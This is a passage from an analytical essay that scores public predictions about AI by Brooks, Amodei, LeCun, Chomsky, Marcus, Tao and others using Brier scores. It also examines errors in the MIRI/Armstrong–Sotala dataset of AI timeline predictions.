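| The "next big thing" after deep learning emerges | 2023 to 2027 | Right | Depends on the meaning of "beyond deep learning" |

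Brooks may have judged his prediction about a conversational agent too harshly. He objects that language models lack a lasting memory of events and don't keep learning, which is largely true. But his prediction was only about an agent that keeps long-term context and converses without obvious repeated patterns.

For the first driverless taxis, the table uses 2022, the date in Brooks's original list and his 2019 scorecard. Both of his 2026 posts give 2021, although he writes that he has never altered that column. The discrepancy is probably a copying error. It doesn't change the result for Phoenix, but it slightly favours Brooks because the earlier date is safer.

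### When is a taxi driverless?

In the most disputed prediction on the list, Brooks gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service in a major American city "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area". Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week across several cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

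Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for years later. He still refused to count it, because remote staff can help a car that gets stuck, for example by telling it to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. The cars depend on this help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary Waymos blocked some junctions.

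This objection follows a definition he had already given in January 2019, when he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's remote staff advise the car without steering it, so it is doubtful that they are "operating" it.

Brooks also applies the rule inconsistently. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's towards his prediction about 50 cities. This is unlikely to change that prediction's outcome, because Waymo has little chance of reaching 50 cities before 2028. Counting them would make his 2032 prediction wrong, but he left that one open.

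Brooks has two other defences. The first is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. He writes that on one ride he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support and still didn't get there. The second defence is better. His 2018 post says that his driving milestones describe "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year by the end of 2025, but revenue alone doesn't show that a business can sustain itself.

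A grader who enforces that condition should leave the prediction open. But most people would call a taxi driverless if it carried them across San Francisco with nobody in the front seat. By that definition, Brooks was wrong by about eight years, and he scores 0.64 if he was 80% sure. The record should show both results.

Brooks still did much better than the car industry. He has kept a list of 20 predictions from executives about self-driving cars, all made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled. His strict definition of self-driving partly explains that result, but several of the executives had expected such cars years before Waymo had any customers.

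### The "next big thing" and what Brooks missed

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He now says it was large language models. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, a month before his window opened, but he argues that it became the big thing only during 2023. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

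Language models are harder to accept as "beyond deep learning", because they are deep neural networks. A commenter called Yann, apparently Yann LeCun, raised this problem in 2018, writing that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, just as the idea of a heat engine had outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he meant only that the excitement would move to a new "poster child", which describes language models well. A grader can reasonably accept this explanation because Brooks gave it years before the outcome, but the prediction is then more about fashion in AI than about technology.

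The growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. SpaceX had launched it 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later. He calculates a growth rate of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. His failure to foresee this is relevant to his AI predictions because he usually argues that hardware spreads slowly. Falcon 9 shows that one determined company can sometimes expand much faster, especially when it is its own biggest customer. SpaceX was the customer for about half of the launches.

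His five newest predictions, which run to the start of 2036, are harder to score. He expects the dexterity of robots in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but thinks it may improve markedly. Without a test, such as how many household objects a robot can pick up and use in an hour, he and a robot maker could look at the same machine in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right.

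### Amodei on code

Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher who runs Anthropic, made a much shorter-range prediction on March 10, 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. He said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions, until AI learned to do those things too.

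Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong in September 2025. Google, which had adopted AI tools early, had put its own share at well over 30% that spring. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, then clarified that this applied to many teams but not all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubted even the claim about Anthropic.

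The share also depends on what counts as code. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines by hand, and AI adds 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts that nobody would otherwise have written. AI has then written 90% of the code, but the programmer writes as much as before. A grader who counts only the code in finished products would get a lower figure.

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Amodei was therefore right about the direction and, for companies like his own, close on the date. If he was 70% to 90% sure, he scores between 0.49 and 0.81 on the worldwide reading, or between 0.01 and 0.09 if a grader accepts that Anthropic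 had reached 90% on time. The record should note that he chose the narrower reading after the deadline, and that his company sells a coding assistant.

AI has increased the amount of code written more than the amount of useful software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise as much as coding activity. If people kept writing as much code as before, a 180% increase would mean that AI wrote 64% of the code. A journalist who knew only the 64% figure would badly overestimate how much more software reached users.

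### From a task to a job

People often explain these cases by distinguishing a task from a job. Suppose a task takes up a fraction t of a job's hours and AI does a fraction a of that task. The same output then needs only 1 − at of the original hours, so employers need as many people as before if demand grows by a factor of 1/(1 − at). For example, if AI does half of a task that fills two-thirds of the day, it saves a third of the hours, and demand has to grow by 50% to keep employment the same.

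Langlotz estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks and projected a 33% cut in hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the cut would come from AI that drafts reports and AI that identifies normal scans nobody needs to read. He expects growth in imaging to more than offset the cut, but his figures suggest the two would roughly cancel out. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, equivalent to growth of about 41% in five years. Multiplying 1.41 by 0.67 gives 0.94, so radiologists would work about 6% fewer hours in total. Across his range, the result runs from 21% more hours to 28% fewer. He adds that his estimated cuts are probably on the high side, since few hospitals will adopt every tool.

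A machine that outperforms radiologists also doesn't necessarily replace them, because the two together may miss less than the machine alone. In Knowable Magazine (2026), Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans, while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would overlook only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. In practice they would overlook more, because people and machines both struggle with faint nodules and doctors sometimes overrule the machine when it is right.

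Even a taxi driver's job includes tasks other than driving. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and other people clean and charge the cars. A human driver does most of this without anyone counting it as a separate task.

Regulation and liability slow adoption further. A company that retrains an approved radiology model needs a new approval, Gans notes, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) recounts its author's joking prediction to a London audience in 2013 that robotaxis would reach the city on June 22, 2026. As the date approached, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. AI spread fastest in programming, where workers rarely need approval from anyone but their employer.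 This is consistent with regulation slowing adoption elsewhere, but AI may also have improved faster at programming because a computer can test code automatically.

The gap between capability and adoption doesn't explain every error. Hinton expected the capability itself too early, so regulation and elastic demand don't fully account for his mistake. Driverless taxis arrived well before Brooks expected, at least by the ordinary meaning of "driverless", but his estimate of how slowly they would spread to 50 cities looks sound. Amodei was most accurate about companies that build AI and least accurate about everyone else, which is consistent with adoption lagging behind capability.

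Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine and argues that, since this canary is "well and truly alive", people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers. This is weak evidence because radiologists have not yet faced a machine that can do all of their reading. Most of the tools that hospitals have bought look for one problem in one kind of image. Hinton suggests call centres as a different test, because he thinks cheaper answers will not lead customers to call much more often. He expects AI to replace all the workers there, but he gave no date.

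## Predictions about what learning machines could not do: language, reasoning and mathematics

Unlike Hinton and Amodei, who predicted what AI would soon do, other researchers predicted its limits. "It can't do that" may be a claim about one program, the method behind it, or AI as a whole. Anyone can quickly test a claim about one program, though the next release may make it out of date. A claim that a method will never succeed can remain unresolved indefinitely.

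Most of the well-known sceptics made claims about a particular method of building AI and did not say that AI is impossible. Yann LeCun expects human-level AI to come from a method other than today's language models. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed the idea that ChatGPT was an early sign of general intelligence, but added, "That day may come."

### LeCun on what text can teach

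In January 2022, LeCun predicted that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text in the world explains it. This is easy to test, and Aschenbrenner (2024) writes in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 passed with ease a year later.

GPT-4's performance can't settle whether LeCun was wrong, because he was talking about training on text alone and GPT-4 could also take in images. His example had also spread across the internet, so a later model could have read the answer. But models trained only on text also answer correctly when the table is changed to a tray and the object to a phone, so his claim was wrong. If he was 95% to 99% sure, his Brier score is between 0.90 and 0.98. He may well have been right that no text spelled out the answer, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text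 spells out.

Many researchers shared his doubt. *PIQA* (2019) introduced a test of physical common sense, with questions such as how to separate an egg yolk using a water bottle. People got about 95% right and the best model about 77%. The paper took this as support for the view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. It added that a program might one day match people through heavy training on similar questions, but that this was "very much not the point". That was a fair warning about the test, but the paper named no result that would count against its view.

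Browning and LeCun predicted in *AI and the limits of language* (August 2022) that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. That prediction is still open. They supported it with claims that are easier to check, including that language models had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph" and could explain long division without being able to do it. A paragraph was already too low an estimate, since GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words, and by 2024 Google had a model that could take in several novels at once. Models can now do long division too.

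In March 2024, LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data as a large language model. He estimated that the model trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) at roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes.

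Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of vision. Children born blind also weaken the argument, because they receive almost none of those 10¹⁵ bytes and still grow up to reason, plan and talk about the physical world. They get a good deal of information from touch and hearing, but the number of bytes through the optic nerve can't be what matters most.

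In the same interview LeCun said that language models lacked, or had only in a primitive form, an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. "They can't really reason and they certainly can't plan," he said. He compared them to a distracted person who answers automatically, one word after another. Six months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a question at length before answering. It still produced one token at a time, which LeCun had described as part of the problem.

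He could reply that he had spoken only of "the type of LLMs that we are working with today", and that o1 was a different kind of system because OpenAI had also trained it by trial and error. That is partly fair, but developers change the type every year, so a claim that covers only the current type is of little use as a forecast.

LeCun's newer statements are just as firm. *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. This prediction is unresolved and may stay so, because no leading company is just scaling up LLMs. After founding AMI Labs to build an alternative, he told an investor that language models were "never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*). But AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day, which requires planning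 in the ordinary sense. LeCun also has a commercial reason to say that his competitors' method will fail, as Amodei does to say that his own will succeed.

*Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with LeCun, suggests that his doubts came from his work on video prediction, a related but harder problem that he knew better than almost anyone. He said he had not been particularly interested in language, and was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to make prediction work for video, and in 2024 he called one family of those attempts "a complete failure".

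Experiments with robots have begun to test the related idea that intelligence needs a body. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) had a language model control a small mobile robot, which it had not been trained to do. The model kept track of objects that had left the camera's view, and after bumping into something it reversed to see what had happened. The study was exploratory, and it doesn't bear on LeCun's claim about text because GPT-5.1 had trained on images.

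### Chomsky on language

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) that machine-learning programs have "ineradicable defects". They wrote that these programs find patterns and predict but can't explain, because explaining requires thinking about what could and could not be the case. For example, someone who understands why an apple falls knows that it would not have fallen without gravity.

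In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that a program "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to other people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. They printed a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of settling Mars, but did not report asking it about this sentence. Current chatbots interpret it correctly, and they also answer questions about apples and gravity correctly. If "may well" means a probability of about 60% to 80%, the prediction's Brier score is between 0.36 and 0.64.

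Chomsky and colleagues expected the mistake because such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), later updated with newer models, tested something close to this by asking models to analyse language as a linguist would. GPT-4 scored about 0.31 at drawing the tree that shows a sentence's structure, and o1 scored between 0.63 and 0.93. GPT-4 scored less than 0.14 at stating when a linguistic rule applies, and o1 scored 0.63. Chomsky and colleagues were therefore roughly right about the programs of March 2023, but it took about eighteen months to show that they were wrong about the method behind them.

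Their best-known technical claim is that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language has rules that no human language has, such as one that depends on counting words. If a program learns such a language as easily as English, it doesn't learn the way children are thought to.

Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it. Judged by how well they predicted unseen text, the models learned real English more efficiently than the altered versions, which counts against Chomsky. A small test in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) had a similar result. The final error was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 for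 reversed text, but the researchers trained only one model on each.

The result looks weaker across many languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found only a "soft preference" for real languages, and the difference was sometimes not significant. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models learned the altered versions as well as the real languages, and some altered versions better. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds that the versions that were hard for models to learn were simply more complex or more random.

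Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 experiment, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people can learn some impossible languages too. In a 2003 study, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. "Equal facility" is too strong as an absolute claim, but a grader should mark the broader question as disputed. The answer also matters little for capability, because being able to learn more languages than people can makes a program a poor model of a child but no worse at English.

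### Marcus's tests and bets

Gary Marcus has done more than the others to make his criticism testable. In January 2020 he published prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. For example, when given one about adding one trophy to two others, it gave a total of five. He concluded that the experiment of learning language from data alone had "so far" failed. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tried the prompts on a later version of GPT-3, adding similar ones in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's by hand. That version got between five and seven right of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed.

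Alexander accepted that Marcus could still be right about the method, since somebody could fix every fault in ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, one at a time without making it intelligent. But he argued that the examples can't be evidence for Marcus's view if each disappears within a year or two. He bet a reader that image generators' errors would disappear in the same way, and announced in 2025 that he had won.

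According to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that returns were diminishing. In a commentary for Fortune (2025), he recalled that "almost the entire elite of deep learning", including LeCun, fought back. The phrase failed badly as a claim about what AI could do, since GPT-4 came out a year later. It has not held up as a claim about how well models predict text either. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Marcus would answer, as he did in Fortune, that predicting words is not comprehension, but he never specified a measurement that would show deep learning had hit a wall.

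Marcus next cited a study in which Apple researchers tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he stressed that even the newest reasoning models failed on larger versions. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. A model that loses its place in such a long list of moves has a reliability problem, and Marcus was right that this matters. But the failure is poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the puzzle, because models can also write a short program that solves it for any number of discs.

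Marcus has a better record when he names a date. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered a bet against this that he would have won, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million.

An earlier offer to bet looks worse. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. Marcus had proposed five tests: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. Forecasters on Metaculus have given a 96% chance that AI will pass at least three of the five before 2030.

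Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus, dated December 30, 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two list ten tasks, none of them physical, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. He pays $20,000 to Marcus's chosen charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 to Brundage's if he wins, so the bet is fair only if Brundage's chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. The terms include a sensible warning not to infer Marcus's confidence from these odds, since he should accept them even if he thinks he has only a 10% chance of winning.

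At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. The LessWrong writer jessicata judged this prediction correct and thought that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

The tasks look much easier in December 2026. One is to convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it had done this for the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Another task is to make a Nobel-worthy discovery with little human help, and the judges might accept a famous theorem. But two others are to write Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays. If the judges reject both, Brundage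 needs all the other eight, including writing obituaries with no invented facts and 10,000 lines of reliably bug-free code.

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 got an A two months later.

### What mathematicians expected

Mathematics is the clearest test of reasoning because a computer can check the answer. Researchers released a set of competition problems called MATH in 2021, when the best model solved about 7%. They wrote that accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, "if trends continue", progress would probably require new algorithms. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, recruited professional forecasters who predicted about 13% by June 2022, and he expected even less progress than they did. The result was 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence,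 and by 2024 models scored above 90%.

The MATH paper was less wrong than this suggests. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, answered each problem 64 times and chose the most common answer, so the gain did not come from size alone. The paper's prediction was also conditional, unlike most predictions of limits.

Timothy Gowers had long expected computers to overtake mathematicians, but he doubted that machine learning, the fashionable method, would achieve this soon. In 2022 he began a project to write programs that find proofs as people do, with little reliance on machine learning. He helped to grade Google DeepMind's AlphaProof when it reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and called one of its constructions well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. He guessed that the field was still a breakthrough or two short of making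 mathematicians redundant. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for gold, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist like Gowers, said the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Gowers thought that solving even one was well beyond the systems of the time. At launch, models solved under 2% of the problems. The next month OpenAI reported about 25% for a new model, o3, though Epoch measured only about 10% for the version released to the public.

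About a quarter of the problems were at the level of olympiads or strong undergraduates, so an overall score is a poor measure of performance on the hardest ones, which Tao may have had in mind. But within two years AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody can now argue that FrontierMath was out of reach for "several years at least". If Tao meant three years and was 80% sure, he scores 0.64.

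Tao did much better in June 2023, when he wrote for Microsoft that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers. This was a bold forecast when ChatGPT often failed at arithmetic. At 80% he scores 0.04, and he was if anything too cautious. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Tao was also right about the tools, because proof checkers are a large part of why people can trust the new results.

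The results of autumn 2026 went further than either Tao or Gowers had forecast in 2024. On October 6 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems no fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the argument.

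These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's description of a system that mostly retrieves what it has stored, or with Chomsky's prediction that machine learning would always be "superficial and dubious". Marcus's position is easier to defend, because he has argued for years that neural networks need to work with explicit symbolic programs, and a proof checker is such a program. But the olympiad systems of 2025 did not use one, and the invariant subspace argument is short enough for people to follow. The models are finding the ideas, while the checker shows that a proof is right and helps in training.

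Some forecasters came close. Christian Szegedy, a highly cited machine-learning researcher, wrote in 2024 that he had moved his date for a superhuman AI mathematician from about 2029 to 2026. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not, within five years, write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal at a cost of at most $100,000 per paper. That quality now looks achievable, so the outcome may depend on the cost.

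### Where the sceptics were right

Marcus has said since 2020 that language models are unreliable, and they still are. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. An 82% average would have astonished people in 2020, but all of the models' work still needed correcting, which makes them a different kind of help from a reliable employee.

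The same kinds of system prove famous theorems. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, takes its title from this unevenness. The unevenness probably arises partly because a model can try a proof thousands of times and a checker will reject the failures, while no program can reliably reject a mediocre report.

LeCun was right about physical skill. He pointed out in 2024 that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and that a 10-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. No robot learns either task that fast. Marcus's 2025 prediction that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 also looks correct.

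Prominent optimists also misjudged AI's capabilities in these years. Hinton's five-year forecast for radiology failed in 2021. In October 2023 Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They granted that the models had many flaws, but by most people's standards those models could not do a day's office work. In March 2025 Amodei's company told the American government to expect, in late 2026 or early 2027, AI that matches Nobel prize winners in most disciplines, works alone for days or weeks and can control physical equipment. That deadline has not passed. AI would meet the forecast if judged on mathematics alone, but Epoch's results suggest that it will not do so in other fields by early 2027.

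Ordinary researchers also erred in both directions. Planned Obsolescence reports that experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated how fast AI would advance in robotics and game-playing, and underestimated how fast it would advance in language.

### Why "cannot" claims fail

The table scores the main claims as if each person had been 90% sure, so that the results are comparable.

| Claim | About | Result by December 2026 | Brier |
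|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: text alone never teaches that the object moves with the table | Method | Wrong | 0.81 |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022: language alone never approximates human intelligence | Method | Open | None |
| LeCun, 2024: language models can't reason or plan | Method | Wrong, unless newer training makes them a new type | 0.81 or none |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: such programs can't explain syntax | Method | Wrong | 0.81 |
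| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: they learn impossible languages equally well | Method | Disputed | None |
| Marcus, 2024: no AI smarter than every human by the end of 2025 | AI as a whole | Right | 0.01 |
| Marcus, 2025: no system does more than four of the ten tasks that year | AI as a whole | Right | 0.01 |
| Tao, 2023: AI is a trustworthy co-author by 2026 | AI as a whole | Right | 0.01 |
| Tao, 2024: FrontierMath resists AI for several years | AI as a whole | Wrong | 0.81 |

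Claims with a date were more accurate than claims about what a method can never do. This is partly because a "not this year" prediction is easy to get right. But the sceptics also saw a system fail and wrongly concluded that the approach behind it would always fail.

A system's vivid failure can be much weaker evidence of a permanent limit than it feels. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a method has a permanent limit that makes the current system certain to fail a test. Without such a limit, the system would still have a 90% chance of failing, because it may be too small or badly trained. After seeing it fail, the researcher should raise the 30% only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32%.

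Repeated failure is more informative. If a method without the limit had a 50% chance of fixing the problem in each new generation, three more generations of failure would raise the 32% to 79%. The problems with Marcus's trophies and LeCun's table didn't last even two generations. Invented facts and careless reports have persisted in every generation since GPT-2, though in a milder form each time, so they are much better candidates for a real limit of the method.

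The other common fault is not specifying a test. "Understand", "reason" and "plan" each cover many abilities, and a critic who doesn't choose one in advance can always move to a harder example when a model passes the last. Optimists can likewise settle for an easier one, as Norvig did when he counted GPT-4 as general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage avoided the problem by agreeing on ten tasks, a cost limit and a panel of judges. They still had to amend the mathematics task after Litt objected to its wording, and it now requires 20 correct conversions out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

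## What collections of public predictions show, and how they mislead

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what people have said about AI, so researchers have also tried to collect every public prediction they could find. The best-known collection is the MIRI dataset, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for predictions made since 1950. They found 257, using a broad definition that included the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

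*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Very few people had named a year by which they thought the chance was 50%, so Armstrong had to turn each statement into a single date. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts. If someone had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to convert, because they could mean a wait of 15 years if read as a range or 30 if read as an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invites other people to make their own estimates and notes that one of the 95 predictions is his own, a 2007 forecast of AI in 2207 that he no longer stood by.

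Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people most often predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". They also concluded that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions, which suggested that expertise adds nothing.

They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of predicted waits, and argued that newer predictions probably suffer from the same biases. The similarity doesn't by itself establish this, because a 20-year forecast made in 2012 could still be right in 2032 even though the same forecast made in 1965 was wrong. Armstrong had conceded in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that AI might really be imminent this time, but he thought it very unlikely that well-informed modern experts would produce the same spread as their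 mistaken predecessors.

### A misread column

The second conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset has no column recording who is an expert. It has a column for how each person reached the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to cover both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' views. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted every prediction with that label as an expert's and the rest as non-experts'. The numbers match exactly, at 62 and 33. Sotala said this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was a mistake.

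An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, but not the AI theorist Marcus Hutter.

Mislabeling some members of two groups makes the groups look more alike. If a fraction e of each group belongs in the other, the measured difference between them is 1 − 2e times the true one. The measured difference would be 80% of the true one if a tenth of each group were misplaced, but only a third of it if a third were misplaced. On a quick look, Grace found about ten clearly doubtful labels and thought another 30 entries were doubtful for other reasons, so mislabeling could have hidden a small difference or a fairly large one.

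By then the claim had also appeared in a second paper. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reported that the predicted dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Even with correct labels, those figures would show only that both groups disagreed among themselves by similar amounts, not which group was closer to the truth.

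Armstrong then compared the predictions by the kind of work each person did. "AGI researchers" here means people who work directly on building human-level AI, and "AI researchers" means everyone else in the field.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
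| All | 36% | 22% |

The AGI researchers and AI researchers now look different, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with seven of 13 AGI researchers (54%) and six of 22 AI researchers (27%). If two of those seven AGI researchers had given other dates, their group's figure would have been 38%.

The first conclusion still holds, but less strongly. Some predictions would fall 10 to 25 years ahead even if nobody favoured that interval. Suppose the predicted waits follow a simple decay curve with a median of 30 years, so that half the predictions fall within 30 years and half of the rest within the next 30. The share between 10 and 25 years would be 0.5^(10/30) − 0.5^(25/30), or 23%. The actual share is 36%, so people seem to prefer that interval, though part of the excess may come from a liking for round numbers such as 20. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues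 still listed this "moving horizon" among the biases of expert forecasts, but warned that the evidence comes from a limited dataset.

### The cleaned dataset

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, also edited the collection down to 65 predictions, a version described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group removed duplicates, repeat predictions that one person made within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and surveys that the original had counted as single predictions. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists was apparently in the original twice under different names, so the answers of 63 people had counted as two predictions.

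Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of those groups had only six people.

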